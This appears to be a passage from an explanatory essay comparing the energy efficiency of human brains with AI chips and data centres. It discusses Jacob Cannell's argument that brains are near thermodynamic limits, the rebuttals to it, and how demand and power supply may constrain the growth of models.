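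Comparing power for the same amount of computation is fairer. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 performs about as many operations per second as one brain. If Colossus 2 runs the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s on its present power, it uses about 680 watts for each brain's worth of computation. If it needs its full planned power of 1,531 megawatts, it uses about 1,100 watts, so the brain would be 34 to 55 times as efficient. But under Carlsmith's wider range of estimates for the brain, the figure for Colossus 2 could be anywhere from 7 watts to 110 kilowatts, so its chips could be more efficient than a brain or thousands of times less efficient.

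The brain's energy advantage looks clearer in learning. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI to learn over a lifetime. A brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in 32 years. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model would have taken about 18,000 megawatt-hours, over 3,000 times as much, if each chip used 700 watts and performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. But Meta can copy the trained network to any number of machines, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

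### Cannell's case that brains are near the physical limit

Jacob Cannell thinks that brains are close to the best energy efficiency any conventional computer can reach. His argument begins with the Landauer limit, a result in physics about the heat released when a computer erases one bit of information. The minimum is

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, this is about 0.02 electronvolts, a tiny amount of energy.

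Cannell argues that a practical computer has to use more than 0.02 electronvolts per bit. Random heat can flip a bit, and at that energy the bit would be wrong nearly half the time. The chance of an error falls exponentially as the energy rises, so he assumes 0.1 electronvolts for a bit that is sometimes wrong and 1 electronvolt for a very reliable one.

He then applies this to wires, which take up much of the space in both brains and chips. He treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which has to spend the energy of one bit to pass the signal on. For a reliable signal, that is about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. He estimates that the brain's nerve fibres have a total length of a billion metres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, and carry about 10 bits a second, which gives

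10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

Synapses add to this. Cannell compares each signal at a synapse to an 8-bit multiplication, which he thinks needs about 100,000 charged particles. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such operations a second, the synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He concludes that the brain uses only about ten times the minimum power.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, disputes each step. When a computer erases a bit, it can in principle recover most of the energy that represents the bit and lose only the Landauer minimum. It could also multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally using less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method needs about 6,000. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

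Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and that the alternatives are impractical for now. Light, for example, can carry signals with little loss, but optical parts are too bulky for the short connections inside a chip. With this reply, he gives up the claim that thermodynamics itself puts the brain near a limit. His remaining claim is about engineering, and a new kind of chip could overturn it.

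Critics also rejected his model of ordinary wires, which treats a wire as a row of separate bits that each have to be copied. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a report on a contest to check his argument, Steven Byrnes considers a wire 0.1 millimetres long. When the voltage at one end rises over 0.1 nanoseconds, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it, so the wire doesn't contain separate bits to copy.

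Ege Erdil suggested testing Cannell's limit on a real cable. Another winner of the contest calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry 160 billion bits a second while losing 0.9 watts as heat. This is about 0.06 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's model implies a minimum of about 10. A physical law about wires should apply to a thick cable as well as to the microscopic wires in a brain or chip, even though the cable could not replace them. The contest's organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, decided that this part of Cannell's model was "likely invalid", though he described himself as a layman.

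Before Cannell wrote, Jess Riedel had said it was very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert argued for expecting some efficiency, because the brain uses so much energy that natural selection has probably strongly favored reducing it (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). They can both be right, because evolution could only improve the cells that already existed. In those cells, a single nerve signal involves thousands of charged atoms crossing a membrane, and the cell then has to pump them back.

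### Ability per watt and total ability

Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, his limit applies to the amount of thinking done per watt, not to the number of watts. If a data centre got only a thousandth as much thinking from each watt as a brain does, 946 megawatts would still do the work of 47,000 brains. Whether one network could use all that power well depends on communication between chips and on the returns on size.

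A commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* similarly calculated that a machine that matched a person while using 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, less than the commenter's local minimum wage. The commenter also expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity for them. Cannell largely agreed, but noted that efficiency matters a great deal for robots and that the world's entire power output would run only about 250 million such machines.

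Cannell's estimates do not rule out brain-sized networks. He calculated that about 1,000 graphics chips would have enough memory to hold one and could run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed, using roughly a kilowatt per copy. He prefers smaller networks because they can learn faster on the same budget. This is an argument about how best to spend money and energy, so the best size could change as either becomes easier to get.

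### Customers instead of offspring

The comparison between developers and natural selection is also limited. An animal has to feed its one brain even when it faces no difficult problem, whereas a developer can sell a small model for routine questions and a large one for difficult research. A customer who wants an email summarized may gain nothing from a better model, while a drug company might pay thousands of dollars for one good answer. So there may not be a single best size, and the largest model could keep growing after most customers had stopped wanting anything larger.

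Investors can also fund a model years before it earns any money, whereas natural selection doesn't favor a larger brain that reduces survival and reproduction for thousands of generations, even if it would eventually be useful. Developers can therefore more easily get past a range of sizes where growth brings little benefit, but they can also build models that never earn back their cost.

Demand could still run out. AI companies' revenue has been growing three- or fourfold a year, but Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains why this growth might slow, as easy improvements run out and most potential customers already use the products. If demand for better models fell, developers would be like the hunters who already catch every deer. They would stop enlarging their models because nobody would pay for the improvement, even if larger models could do more.

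The energy supply also grows at a different rate. Our ancestors' daily energy use rose by several hundred kilocalories over millions of years, while the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, six more doublings would take three and a half years and would cut the 68-year training run to about one year.

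Growth that fast can't continue for long, even if chips become more efficient. If the power of the largest site also doubled every seven months, it would exceed the world's present electricity output in about seven years. Epoch AI expects the largest site by 2028 to be Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts, only a little more than twice today's record. Power may therefore slow the growth of models well before or well after they reach brain scale, depending on how much computation engineers can get from each watt.
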